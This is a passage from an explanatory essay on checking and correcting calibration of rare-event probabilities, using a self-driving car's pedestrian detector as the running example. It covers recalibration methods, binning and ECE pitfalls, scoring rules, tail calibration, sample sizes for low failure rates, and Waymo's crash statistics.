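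The data requirement is also large. A 182-day window has 4,368 hours, of which about 83 would have negative prices at the average rate. At a rate of one in 10,000 hours, most windows would have none.

The car's yes/no question has no severity to correct. The frequency step multiplies the odds by a constant, which is the same as Platt scaling with α = 1. The full method would be more useful for a quantity such as how hard the vehicle ahead will brake.

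### Evidence on rare classes

Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. They ranked them by the Brier score, partly because log loss can be infinite. For yes/no questions, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration performed best on average, and smooth curves generally beat step functions. On older models for tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected predictions. The gains were much clearer on images, but there were only 13 yes/no image experiments, and five of them involved classifying pictures as animals or machines. With several classes, the best method was a form of matrix scaling, in which each corrected logit can depend on all the original ones. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) had designed this method, with penalties to limit overfitting, in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*.

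*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 classifiers on tabular yes/no tasks. On average, Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression slightly raised log loss but lowered the Brier score by 3.7%. Predicted probabilities of zero would produce this pattern, because log loss penalises a wrong zero heavily and the Brier score penalises it only mildly. Several of the strongest models rarely benefited from any correction. Manokhin and Grønhaug note that the effect of the correction itself is hard to isolate, because setting aside cases for calibration left fewer for training.

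Other studies favour isotonic regression. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), isotonic regression was the best method for four of five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Temperature scaling could not correct the tree ensembles trained with class weights, whose predictions cluster near 0 and 1. The decision experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues also favoured isotonic regression, but the lowest decision threshold they tested was 1%.

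The best driving example is a study of lane changes. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering*, used drone recordings of highway traffic to predict whether a vehicle would change lanes within the next few seconds. Their two models, neither of them a neural network, update the probability with each video frame. All three corrections lowered the ECE for "lane change":

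| Model | No correction | Isotonic | Beta | Venn–Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Boosted trees | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.034 |

Isotonic regression scored best on both models, but binned ECE tends to favour methods that produce step functions, as Berta and colleagues point out. Kılınç and colleagues also balanced the classes for training and for testing accuracy, whereas most vehicles on a real highway stay in their lane at any given moment. If one moment in 20 preceded a lane change, a 10% prediction that was correct for balanced data should be about 0.6% on the road.

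Kılınç and colleagues also cite a driving model for which temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.043 to 0.038. The earlier example with blurred figures shows that ECE can improve while decisions about rare cases get worse. None of these rankings is based on errors near 0.1%, so they are useful for choosing methods to try but not for deciding which one the car should use.

### Choosing by the number of people held out

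The engineer should first undo any known distortion, such as that caused by resampling the training data. If the decision depends only on the "person" class, merging all the other classes leaves a single yes/no probability to correct. Correcting each class separately and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 would change the corrected probability of a person.

The next step is to count the people whom the network rated near the threshold, because a person rated at 95% is little help in judging whether a rating of 0.05% is accurate. A reasonable range is from a tenth of the threshold to ten times it, here 0.01% to 1%. Fitting the correction only to objects in this range also stops the common cases outside it from determining the result.

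If the range contains k people, a constant added to the logits is typically off by about 1/√k. With ten people this is 0.32, and an error twice as large would change a probability by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of two that most designers could accept. A slope needs more data. With 50 people whose logits have a standard deviation of 1, α is typically off by about 0.14, which changes a probability by about a third at two logits from their average. Isotonic regression needs about ten people in every step. This suggests the following rough limits, which come from the arithmetic and not from experiments:

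| People held out near the threshold | Correction to try |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | none beyond undoing known distortions |
| 10 to 50 | a constant added to the logits (Platt scaling with α = 1) |
| 50 to a few hundred | Platt scaling on logits, or beta calibration |
| More than a few hundred | also Venn–Abers prediction, or isotonic regression without zeros |

Even ten people require about 10,000 held-out objects if the average probability in the range is 0.1%.

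The engineer should then compare the candidates, including no correction, by the total harm from misses and false alarms on data not used for fitting. With so few people in the data, it helps to split it into parts and test on each part in turn after fitting on the rest, so that every person is used for both. Finally, the engineer should find the original prediction that the correction turns into 0.1%. For a temperature of 1.5, it is 0.003%, which means about one such object in 30,000 would be a person if the network's original numbers were right. The held-out data would need to include many times 30,000 of these objects to show whether the car should stop for them.

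## Checking calibration where the predictions are small

Whether or not the engineer recalibrates the network, its probabilities need to be checked on objects not used in training or recalibration. Suppose such a test set contains 200,000 objects, 616 of them people. The engineer groups the objects by predicted probability and counts the people in each range. The expected number of people in a range is the sum of the predictions in that range.

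| Predicted probability | Objects | Mean prediction | Expected people | Actual people | Actual share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.01% | 120,000 | 0.003% | 3.6 | 7 | 0.006% (0.002–0.012%) |
| 0.01–0.03% | 40,000 | 0.02% | 8 | 18 | 0.045% (0.027–0.071%) |
| 0.03–0.1% | 20,000 | 0.06% | 12 | 31 | 0.16% (0.11–0.22%) |
| 0.1–1% | 14,000 | 0.3% | 42 | 64 | 0.46% (0.35–0.58%) |
| 1–10% | 5,000 | 3% | 150 | 158 | 3.2% (2.7–3.7%) |
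| above 10% | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 338 | 34% (31–37%) |

### From the total to the subgroups

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) orders the checks from least to most demanding, starting with the totals. The predictions add up to 615.6 expected cases and the test set contains 616, so the ratio of observed to expected is 1.00. A ratio far from 1 is worth finding early because it often has a simple cause, such as uncorrected resampling.

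Miscalibration can also matter a great deal in practice. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated the risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the first selected 110.

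The car's ratio of 1.00 is misleading, though. The top range contains 62 fewer people than predicted and the other five together contain 62 more, so the errors cancel.

The next check fits a straight line on the logit scale. If z is the logit of the prediction and q the true probability, the engineer finds the a and b that minimise log loss in

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + bz

This is the same fit as Platt scaling, used here to describe the error instead of correcting it. If we assign each object the mean prediction for its range, the calibration slope b is 0.87 and a is −0.34, so the network is overconfident at both ends.

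Researchers use "intercept" for two different numbers. The a above comes from a fit with a free slope and describes predictions near 50%, which here should be about 42%. The other, *calibration-in-the-large*, comes from a fit with the slope fixed at 1 and shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. It is 0.00 for the test set. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* reports both, so readers can tell which is which.

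A good slope and intercept don't guarantee good probabilities at every level of risk, because a calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal even when the straight line fitted to it stays close. The fit also depends mostly on the range where most people's predictions fall, and 496 of the 616 people have predictions above 1%.

The third check is a *reliability diagram*, which plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. On a linear axis ten centimetres long, everything below 1% would occupy one millimetre, so both axes should be logarithmic. Equal distances then represent equal ratios, and the point for predictions from 0.03% to 0.1% lies visibly above the diagonal because the observed frequency is 2.6 times the predicted probability.

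Lane recommends placing each point at the mean prediction in its bin rather than at the bin's centre. This matters more for wide bins on a logarithmic axis, where most objects usually lie near the lower end of the bin. The intervals should be calculated from the count of people. The common "plus or minus two standard errors" gives a negative lower limit when a bin contains one person, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. A bin with no people has only an upper limit and no point.

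The diagram supports a different decision for the 20,000 objects rated between 0.03% and 0.1%. The car drives on for all of them, but the interval for their true share lies entirely above the threshold of 0.1%. Driving on costs 31,000, while stopping for all of them would have cost 19,969.

Before lowering the threshold, the engineer should repeat the checks within the conditions that matter, such as darkness, rain and each type of road. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* gives similar advice for medicine, where the groups might be regions or ethnic groups, and asks for confidence intervals in each. Splitting the two ranges just below the threshold by lighting gives:

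| Predicted probability | Lighting | Objects | Expected people | Actual people | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01–0.03% | day | 30,000 | 6 | 6 | 0.02% |
| 0.01–0.03% | night | 10,000 | 2 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 0.03–0.1% | day | 15,000 | 9 | 10 | 0.07% |
| 0.03–0.1% | night | 5,000 | 3 | 21 | 0.42% |

The daytime predictions are about right, but the night predictions are too low by a factor of between six and seven. Correcting all the predictions with the fitted line would raise 0.06% to 0.11%. The car would then stop for many daytime objects that it should pass, and it would still drive on when it should stop for night objects rated 0.02%.

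It is better to leave the daytime predictions in these two ranges unchanged and add about 1.9 to the logits at night, since ln(33/5) is about 1.9. If the car stopped for all the night objects in the two ranges, the total loss for these 60,000 objects would fall from 49,000 to about 31,000. Stopping for everything rated above 0.03%, day or night, would only reduce it to about 38,000.

Chance can't plausibly explain finding 33 people where the network predicted five. Smaller differences need more caution, because an engineer who checks twenty subgroups should expect about one to fall outside its 95% interval by chance. Even the night correction needs confirmation on new data, because the engineer used the same 33 people to find the error and to estimate its size.

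Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. The test set of 616 people meets this minimum, but only 56 of them have predictions below the threshold. The number of people needed to check small probabilities must be calculated separately. Van Calster and colleagues call *strong* calibration, the most demanding level, utopian. It would require the right probability for every possible combination of inputs.

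### How the choice of bins changes the ECE

Instead of a diagram, most papers report only the ECE. For N predictions sorted into bins, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean prediction in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b. The car makes the wrong decision for thousands of objects at night, even though the ECE with the six ranges above is only 0.0006.

Calibration checks usually group predictions into ten or fifteen bins of equal width. With ten bins, the first covers predictions from 0 to 10%, which includes 199,000 of the 200,000 objects in the test set. Their mean prediction is 0.11% and the observed frequency is 0.14%, so the average is only slightly too low and hides the worst underestimates.

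Errors within a bin can even cancel completely. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 objects a 0.01% probability of being a person, but 100 of them are people. It gives another 10,000 objects a probability of 2%, and 101 of those are people. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall in the lowest bin, where the network predicts 201 people and there are 201, so the ECE is zero. Yet the risk in the first group is a hundred times higher than predicted, and the car drives past all 100 people in that group.

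Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because ECE counts chance differences between predicted and observed frequencies as miscalibration. Suppose 10,000 objects each have a 0.1% probability of being a person, and a perfectly calibrated network predicts exactly that. If all the objects share one bin, chance alone gives an average ECE of 0.00025. With 100 objects per bin, most bins contain no person and a few contain one, and the average rises to 0.0018, almost twice the predicted probability.

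A reliability diagram can depend heavily on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different diagrams. A larger sample reduces such differences, but the diagram still depends on the choice of bins.

No method can estimate ECE reliably without assumptions about how miscalibration varies. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof of this for the squared version, which averages squared gaps. If a network's predictions cover an interval around some value c, then for any estimator there is a situation in which its average error is at least c(1 − c)/2, however large the sample. For c = 50%, that is 0.125. When almost every prediction is unique, the data can't show whether cases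 at 50.001% and 50.002% are all coin tosses, or whether those at 50.001% always turn out positive and those at 50.002% never do. Estimating ECE therefore requires some smoothing, and binning is a crude way to do it.

### Alternatives to equal-width bins

Bins with equal numbers of cases follow the data more closely. Ten such bins would each hold 20,000 cases from the test set. One would match the range from 0.03% to 0.1% exactly, so the error there would be easy to see. However, the six lowest bins would contain only seven people in total, and the highest would combine every prediction from 0.1% upwards. For a rare danger, bins with roughly equal numbers of *expected* people, and a boundary at the action threshold, make more sense.

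CORP, a method by Dimitriadis and colleagues, removes the need to choose bins. It runs isotonic regression on the test data and plots the result against the original predictions. Each flat step acts as a bin, and its height is the observed frequency in that bin. For one of the Niamey forecast systems, all forecasts between 17% and 38% formed a single step at 12.5%. Assuming that a higher prediction never means a lower risk, no other bins would give better recalibrated forecasts on the same data.

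CORP adds a *consistency band* to show how far chance could move the steps. It repeatedly simulates outcomes as if the predictions were right, redraws the curve each time and marks where 90% of the curves lie. A step outside the band is evidence of miscalibration. The band assumes that cases are independent, as does the guarantee for Venn–Abers prediction. As in recalibration, a lowest step at zero reflects too little data and doesn't show that the risk is zero.

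The rank-based measure that Chatterjee and Barber propose needs no bins either. Sort the n cases by prediction, subtract each prediction f from its outcome y, and multiply each difference by that of its neighbour:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours have almost the same prediction, so if the network is calibrated at that prediction, their two differences between outcome and prediction vary independently around zero and the products average zero. If the predictions are 2 percentage points too low, both differences average 0.02 and the product averages 0.0004, the squared gap. Averaged over samples, the measure never exceeds the true squared ECE, and with at least four cases this average is zero only if calibration is perfect. The gap between this average and the squared ECE shrinks in proportion to 1/n when miscalibration changes smoothly with the prediction.

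Squaring makes errors in small probabilities hard to detect. If every object rated near 0.01% had a true probability of 1%, rankECE would be only about 0.0001. Chatterjee and Barber give a test that is valid for any sample size, but by its formula the engineer would need about 26,000 of these objects before the average value of rankECE exceeded the test's 5% limit. About 260 of those objects would be people, while the network predicted fewer than three. Counting the people would have revealed the error after a few hundred objects. RankECE is more useful for finding an unexpected pattern among common outcomes.

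#### Tests that return a p-value

Many medical papers use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into groups, usually ten, and adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by its variance. Both guides quoted above advise against it. The grouping is arbitrary, and the p-value gives neither the size nor the direction of the error. When outcomes are rare, a single case can also push the total past the test's usual cutoff, which is about 15.5 for ten groups. If a group has an expected count of 0.01 and one patient in it has the outcome, that group adds about 98.

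Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, compared about 30 tests in simulations. Five had high power and a correct rate of false rejections. The McCullagh and Osius–Rojek tests adjust the classical chi-square statistic, the le Cessie test is a score test, and the Stute–Zhu test uses a simulated reference distribution. The GiViTI test adds curvature to the straight-line fit above and can provide a confidence band around the result. Many of the tests failed to give valid conclusions on a real dataset of birth weights. Ebrahim recommends combining several tests with a calibration plot.

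In that study, "sparse" means that hardly any two cases share the same inputs, not that positives are rare, so its results may not carry over to the car. In a chi-square statistic computed over individual objects, an object given a 0.01% probability of being a person contributes 9,999 if it is one, while the expected total for 10,000 such objects is 10,000. The total therefore depends almost entirely on whether those objects happen to include no people, one or two.

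Lane also warns that in large samples, every real network will fail a test for perfect calibration. A rejection shows that the error isn't exactly zero, which the engineer already knew. The intervals in the first table are more useful because the engineer can compare them with the threshold.

### Scoring a prediction of 0.01% when the truth is 1%

A score for the whole test set should at least be proper. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures for this property in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Accuracy, F1 and all other measures that first classify cases at a threshold are improper unless the threshold is 50% or the base rate. For most purposes, they recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predictions for each outcome.

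Proper scores still differ greatly in how they treat small probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 1%. The best possible Brier score is 0.0099 (counting only the class "person"), and predicting 0.01% instead raises the score by only 0.0001, or about 1%. The best possible log loss is 0.056, and the same prediction raises it by 0.036, as calculated earlier, which is almost two thirds.

The *Itakura–Saito loss* depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the prediction p:

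q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

It is zero when p = q. For the error above, the ratio is 100 and the loss is 94.4. The loss would be the same for a true probability of one in a million and a prediction of one in 100 million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used it for this reason, so that the most common outputs would not dominate the comparison. The table gives the extra loss from the three errors used earlier:

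| Predicted | True | Brier score | Log loss | Itakura–Saito | Regret for the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 94.4 | 9.01 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 49% | 29% | 0.04 | 0.083 | 0.12 | 0 |

Only the Itakura–Saito loss puts the three errors in the same order as the regret. This is partly luck, because the loss doesn't depend on the car's threshold. It would also be 94.4 for a prediction of 0.0001% when the true probability is 0.01%, even though that error doesn't change what the car does.

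The choice between the Brier score and log loss also affects which errors stand out in the test set. Measured by the Brier score, 98% of the miscalibration in the first table comes from predictions above 10%. Measured by log loss, those predictions account for 28%, and the range from 0.03% to 0.1% contributes the most, at 35%.

The true probability that a given object is a person is unknown, but the Itakura–Saito loss can also be computed from outcomes, as y/p + ln p, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a person and 0 otherwise. This version is proper but very noisy. A person given a prediction of 0.01% adds 10,000 to the total loss, so one more person appearing by chance among 10,000 such objects raises the average by 1.

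A prediction of zero makes the loss infinite even when the true probability is tiny. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, suggest a family of scores that avoids this. Each score adds up penalties over every probability t between the prediction and the truth, with weight 1/(t + ε)^α. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the prediction is zero.

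The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, α = 0 gives squared error, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1 is close to log loss for small probabilities. At α = 1.5, predicting a hundredth of the true probability is as bad as predicting a hundred times the true probability. The underestimate is worse than the overestimate if α is above 1.5, and less bad if α is below it. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, changing this balance could reverse the ranking of two estimation methods, because one of them tended to overestimate.

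The squared difference between the logarithms of p and q looks simpler, but it is not a proper scoring rule. If an object is equally likely to belong to a group with a true probability of 1% or one with 0.01%, its overall probability is 0.505%. The squared logarithmic error is lowest for a prediction of 0.1%, at which stopping and continuing would seem equally good, even though the car should clearly stop.

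### Tail calibration for speeds and amounts

When a system predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the speed of a possible impact, tail calibration requires it to predict correctly both how often extreme values occur and how large they are, as with the wind forecasts discussed earlier. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) checks these two requirements separately for values above a high threshold t. In its formulas, F(y) is the predicted probability of a value up to y.

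The check on *occurrence* divides the number of values above t by the sum of the predicted probabilities of exceeding t, each equal to 1 − F(t). If the predicted probabilities of an impact above 50 km/h add up to 20 over many encounters, and 30 such impacts occur, the ratio is 1.5 and the predicted probabilities are too low.

To check *severity*, calculate for each value y above t

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

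Suppose the forecast gave a 2% chance of an impact above 50 km/h and a 0.5% chance of one above 70 km/h, and the actual impact was at 70 km/h. Three quarters of the predicted chance of exceeding 50 km/h was for speeds between 50 and 70 km/h, so z is 0.75. Over many impacts above 50 km/h, the values of z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, these impacts tend to be faster than predicted.

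A forecast can meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, a forecast that halves every probability above 50 km/h gets the occurrence wrong but leaves z unchanged. A yes/no prediction has only an occurrence to check, so the check is the ratio of the number of people who had the event to the number expected.

Forecasts of a quantity are usually called calibrated if outcomes fall evenly across the forecast distribution, with a tenth in each tenth of the predicted probability. Forecasts can pass this check and still be badly wrong in the tail. Allen and colleagues prove this with an example, restated here in temperatures. Suppose the daily maximum is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30 degrees. On half the days, chosen at random, the forecast divides its probability equally between 10–20 and 20–30 degrees, and on the other days between 20–30 and 30–40.

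On the first kind of day, every outcome lands in the upper half of the forecast distribution, and on the second kind, in the lower half. Over all days, the outcomes' positions within the forecast distributions are spread perfectly evenly. But the forecast chance of more than 29 degrees is 5% on the first kind of day and 55% on the second, which averages 30%, while the true chance is 10%. Temperatures above 30 degrees never occur, yet the forecasts give them an average chance of 25%.

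A good overall score can't rule out such errors. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail and still get an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. They show that combining several scoring rules doesn't help.

They then tested four methods on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two of the methods corrected the weather model's output with a fitted curve, one logistic and one from extreme value theory. The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better and would generally have passed existing reliability checks. But their tails were too thin, so they were severely miscalibrated above 10 and 15 millimetres, which only about 1% and 0.5% of measurements exceed.

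The extreme-value forecasts were much better, but they clearly failed the severity test at 5 millimetres, and the occurrence test at 15 millimetres gave a p-value of 0.04. The engineer always has to compromise on the threshold, since a higher one is closer to the events of interest but leaves fewer events to count.

### Why disasters alone are a bad test

To check whether a network is calibrated at 0.05%, we need to count how many of all the objects it rated at 0.05% were people. Looking only at the prediction for a person who was hit can make a calibrated network seem incompetent. Even if the network is calibrated, one in 2,000 objects rated at 0.05% is a person, and some of those people will be hit.

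Judging forecasts only on the cases where disaster happened also rewards exaggeration. In the earlier example, the 10,000 objects include five people, all among the 1,000 dim shapes. A network that gives every object a 50% chance of being a person would keep the car from ever moving, yet on the five people alone its total log loss is only 3.5, compared with 26.5 for the true probabilities. Over all 10,000 objects, its total is 6,931, compared with 31.5 for the true probabilities.

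*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. It compares the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 too high. Over all outcomes, the best possible forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, and the other had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the forecast that was always too high had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

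Courts and newspapers make this selection too. Lerch and colleagues cite the Italian scientists who were convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court in Rome upheld their acquittal in 2015. A forecaster who expects to be judged this way has an incentive to predict disaster.

The remedy is to group cases by the network's prediction, as a reliability diagram does, rather than by the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends this because grouping by outcome makes even calibrated forecasts of extreme events look too low. If extreme values deserve more emphasis, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted proper scores, which still count every case. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar solution for single-number forecasts.

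A fleet operator therefore has to decide in advance which data to keep. If cars save footage only after a collision or a hard stop, the archive will have footage of the people they hit but of few of the harmless objects they passed, so nobody can calculate the observed frequency at any predicted probability. Saving a random one in 1,000 of the objects each car passes would be enough to recover the missing count, as long as the engineer gives each one a weight of 1,000.

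## Collecting enough evidence for a one-in-ten-thousand claim

A fleet that saves a random sample of the objects it passes also has to save enough of them. Suppose an engineer wants to check the objects that the network rates at 0.01%. If a share q of them are people and the objects are independent, the chance that n objects include no person is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

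For q = 0.01%, n is about 30,000. An engineer who checks that many objects and finds no person can put the rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 0.01% or more, a sample of that size would contain no person at most 5% of the time. The sample has to be larger if it does contain people:

| People found | Objects needed to put the rate below 0.01% | Objects needed to put it below 0.1% |
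|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 17,000 |

The strictest of these tests allows no people among 30,000 objects that the network gives a 0.01% probability of being a person. A network whose 0.01% is exactly right will usually fail, because that many objects contain three people on average. Even if the true rate were 0.001%, a quarter of such samples would contain at least one person. But the car's decision depends only on whether the rate is below its threshold of 0.1%, and finding at most one person among 4,740 objects would show that it is. If the true rate is 0.01%, the network passes this test 92% of the time.

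The worse a miss is relative to a needless stop, the larger the sample must be. If M is the harm from a miss and F is the harm from a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is about F/M, so a sample with no positives must contain about 3M/F objects to support a probability below that threshold. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the sample must contain about 300,000 objects.

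Estimating the rate takes more data than putting a limit on it. At a rate of 0.01%, 100,000 objects contain about ten people, and the estimate is typically off by 1/√10, or 32%. If the engineer finds ten, the 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.018%. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 100 people, and therefore about a million objects.

### Frames, drives and hospitals

These figures assume independent objects. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 30,000 frames in 17 minutes. If those frames show 300 objects for 100 frames each, the engineer has only 300 independent cases, because an object that is harmless in one frame is harmless in all of them. Finding no person among the 300 objects puts the rate below 1%, whereas finding none among 30,000 independent objects would put it below 0.01%.

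The same problem arises in *TRUST*, a study of breast screening (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026). One of its datasets has 26,988 images from 5,997 examinations. The study calculates its confidence limits from examinations rather than images, because images of one patient share her anatomy and the machine's settings.

Different objects on the same drive can also be related. Suppose the people whom the network rates at 0.01% appear only near street carnivals. One drive in 100 passes a carnival, and on that drive people make up 1% of the objects with this rating, so the overall rate is 0.01%. If an engineer checks 1,000 objects with this rating from each of 30 drives, there is a 74% chance that none of the drives passed a carnival. Finding no people among those 30,000 objects is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low.

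The usual correction divides the number of objects by the *design effect*:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of objects per drive, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two objects from the same drive. In the carnival example ρ is only 0.0099, but the divisor is 10.9, so the 30,000 objects are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. More objects from the same drives would hardly help, because 30 drives can provide the equivalent of at most 30/ρ, or about 3,000, independent objects. If each of the 30,000 objects came from a different drive, they would all count in full.

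If the drives are of similar length, the engineer can estimate the design effect by dividing the variance of the number of people per drive by its mean. In the carnival example, the variance is 1.09 and the mean is 0.1, which again gives 10.9. If no drive contains a person, this calculation is impossible, but the engineer can measure the clustering of a more common outcome, such as people with ratings between 1% and 10%, and assume that the rare cases cluster to the same degree. Without that assumption, it is safest to count drives. Thirty drives without a person show only that fewer than 9.5% of drives contain one.

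A hundred thousand scans from a single hospital may establish the error rate there very precisely and still reveal little about the rate at another hospital, because the scans share machines, staff and a local population. If a network fails at one hospital in 20, testers need 59 hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one where it fails.

### What test driving can show

The zero-event bound is the basis of a long-standing argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

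Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Based on the trends they fitted to six programs, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For a slower system that receives one input a minute and can be tested at a thousand times its normal speed, it would still take 19 to 66 years.

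Their argument has an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. A car's network can also process recorded images much faster than the car can capture new ones, so testing is limited by the time it takes to collect independent encounters.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-event bound to driverless cars. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected, and would occupy the same hundred cars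 for 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate this level of safety before a car goes on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost driven the shorter distance, mostly with paying passengers instead of test drivers. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Drivers with the 2013 death rate would have caused about three deaths over that distance, but even without any deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the test requires. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately from other serious ones.

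The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The next table uses the data that Waymo published for 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026. The last column allows for chance in Waymo's own number of crashes but treats the human benchmark as exact:

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
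| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83–99% |

The estimate for all injuries has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction from an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles. In insurance records covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

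These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, and gives no margin of error. Without correcting for these unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by US motor insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent than human drivers'. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

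It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. The data do not cover snow, and the benchmark leaves out motorways. The data also combine years of software versions, and the company is now introducing a sixth generation of its system. Crash counts also do not show whether the cars' predicted probabilities are calibrated. A network might underestimate the risk from dim shapes at night, but the car could still avoid most collisions because it drives slowly in the dark.

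*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about an autonomous car except its mileage. No company would develop such a car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety before it is driven, so the relevant question is how much confidence the driving adds.

Suppose a design either works as intended and causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or has a hidden flaw and causes five. After 50 million miles without a death, an engineer who was 90% sure the design had no flaw should be 99% sure, and one who was 50% sure should be 92% sure. The driving makes both engineers more confident, but their final confidence still depends on their reasons for trusting the design at the start.

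### Finding more people without driving further

An engineer can also use *stratified sampling* to find more people among the recorded objects. The engineer divides the objects into groups, checks a larger share of the objects in the groups most likely to contain people, and then weights each checked object by the number of objects it represents.

Suppose the fleet has recorded ten million objects that the network gave about a 0.01% probability of being a person, and 1,000 of them are people. The engineer can check 20,000 objects. A random sample of that size would contain about two people, and the estimated rate would typically be off by 71%. The engineer instead runs a slower, more accurate detector on the recordings, and it flags 100,000 objects, including 900 of the people. The engineer then checks 10,000 of the flagged objects and 10,000 of the others.

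The flagged objects should include about 90 people, each with a weight of 10. The unflagged objects each have a weight of 990 and will probably include no people. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error falls to 33%. In most samples, though, the engineer will find people only among the flagged objects and estimate a total of about 900. A single person among the unflagged objects would add 990 to that estimate.

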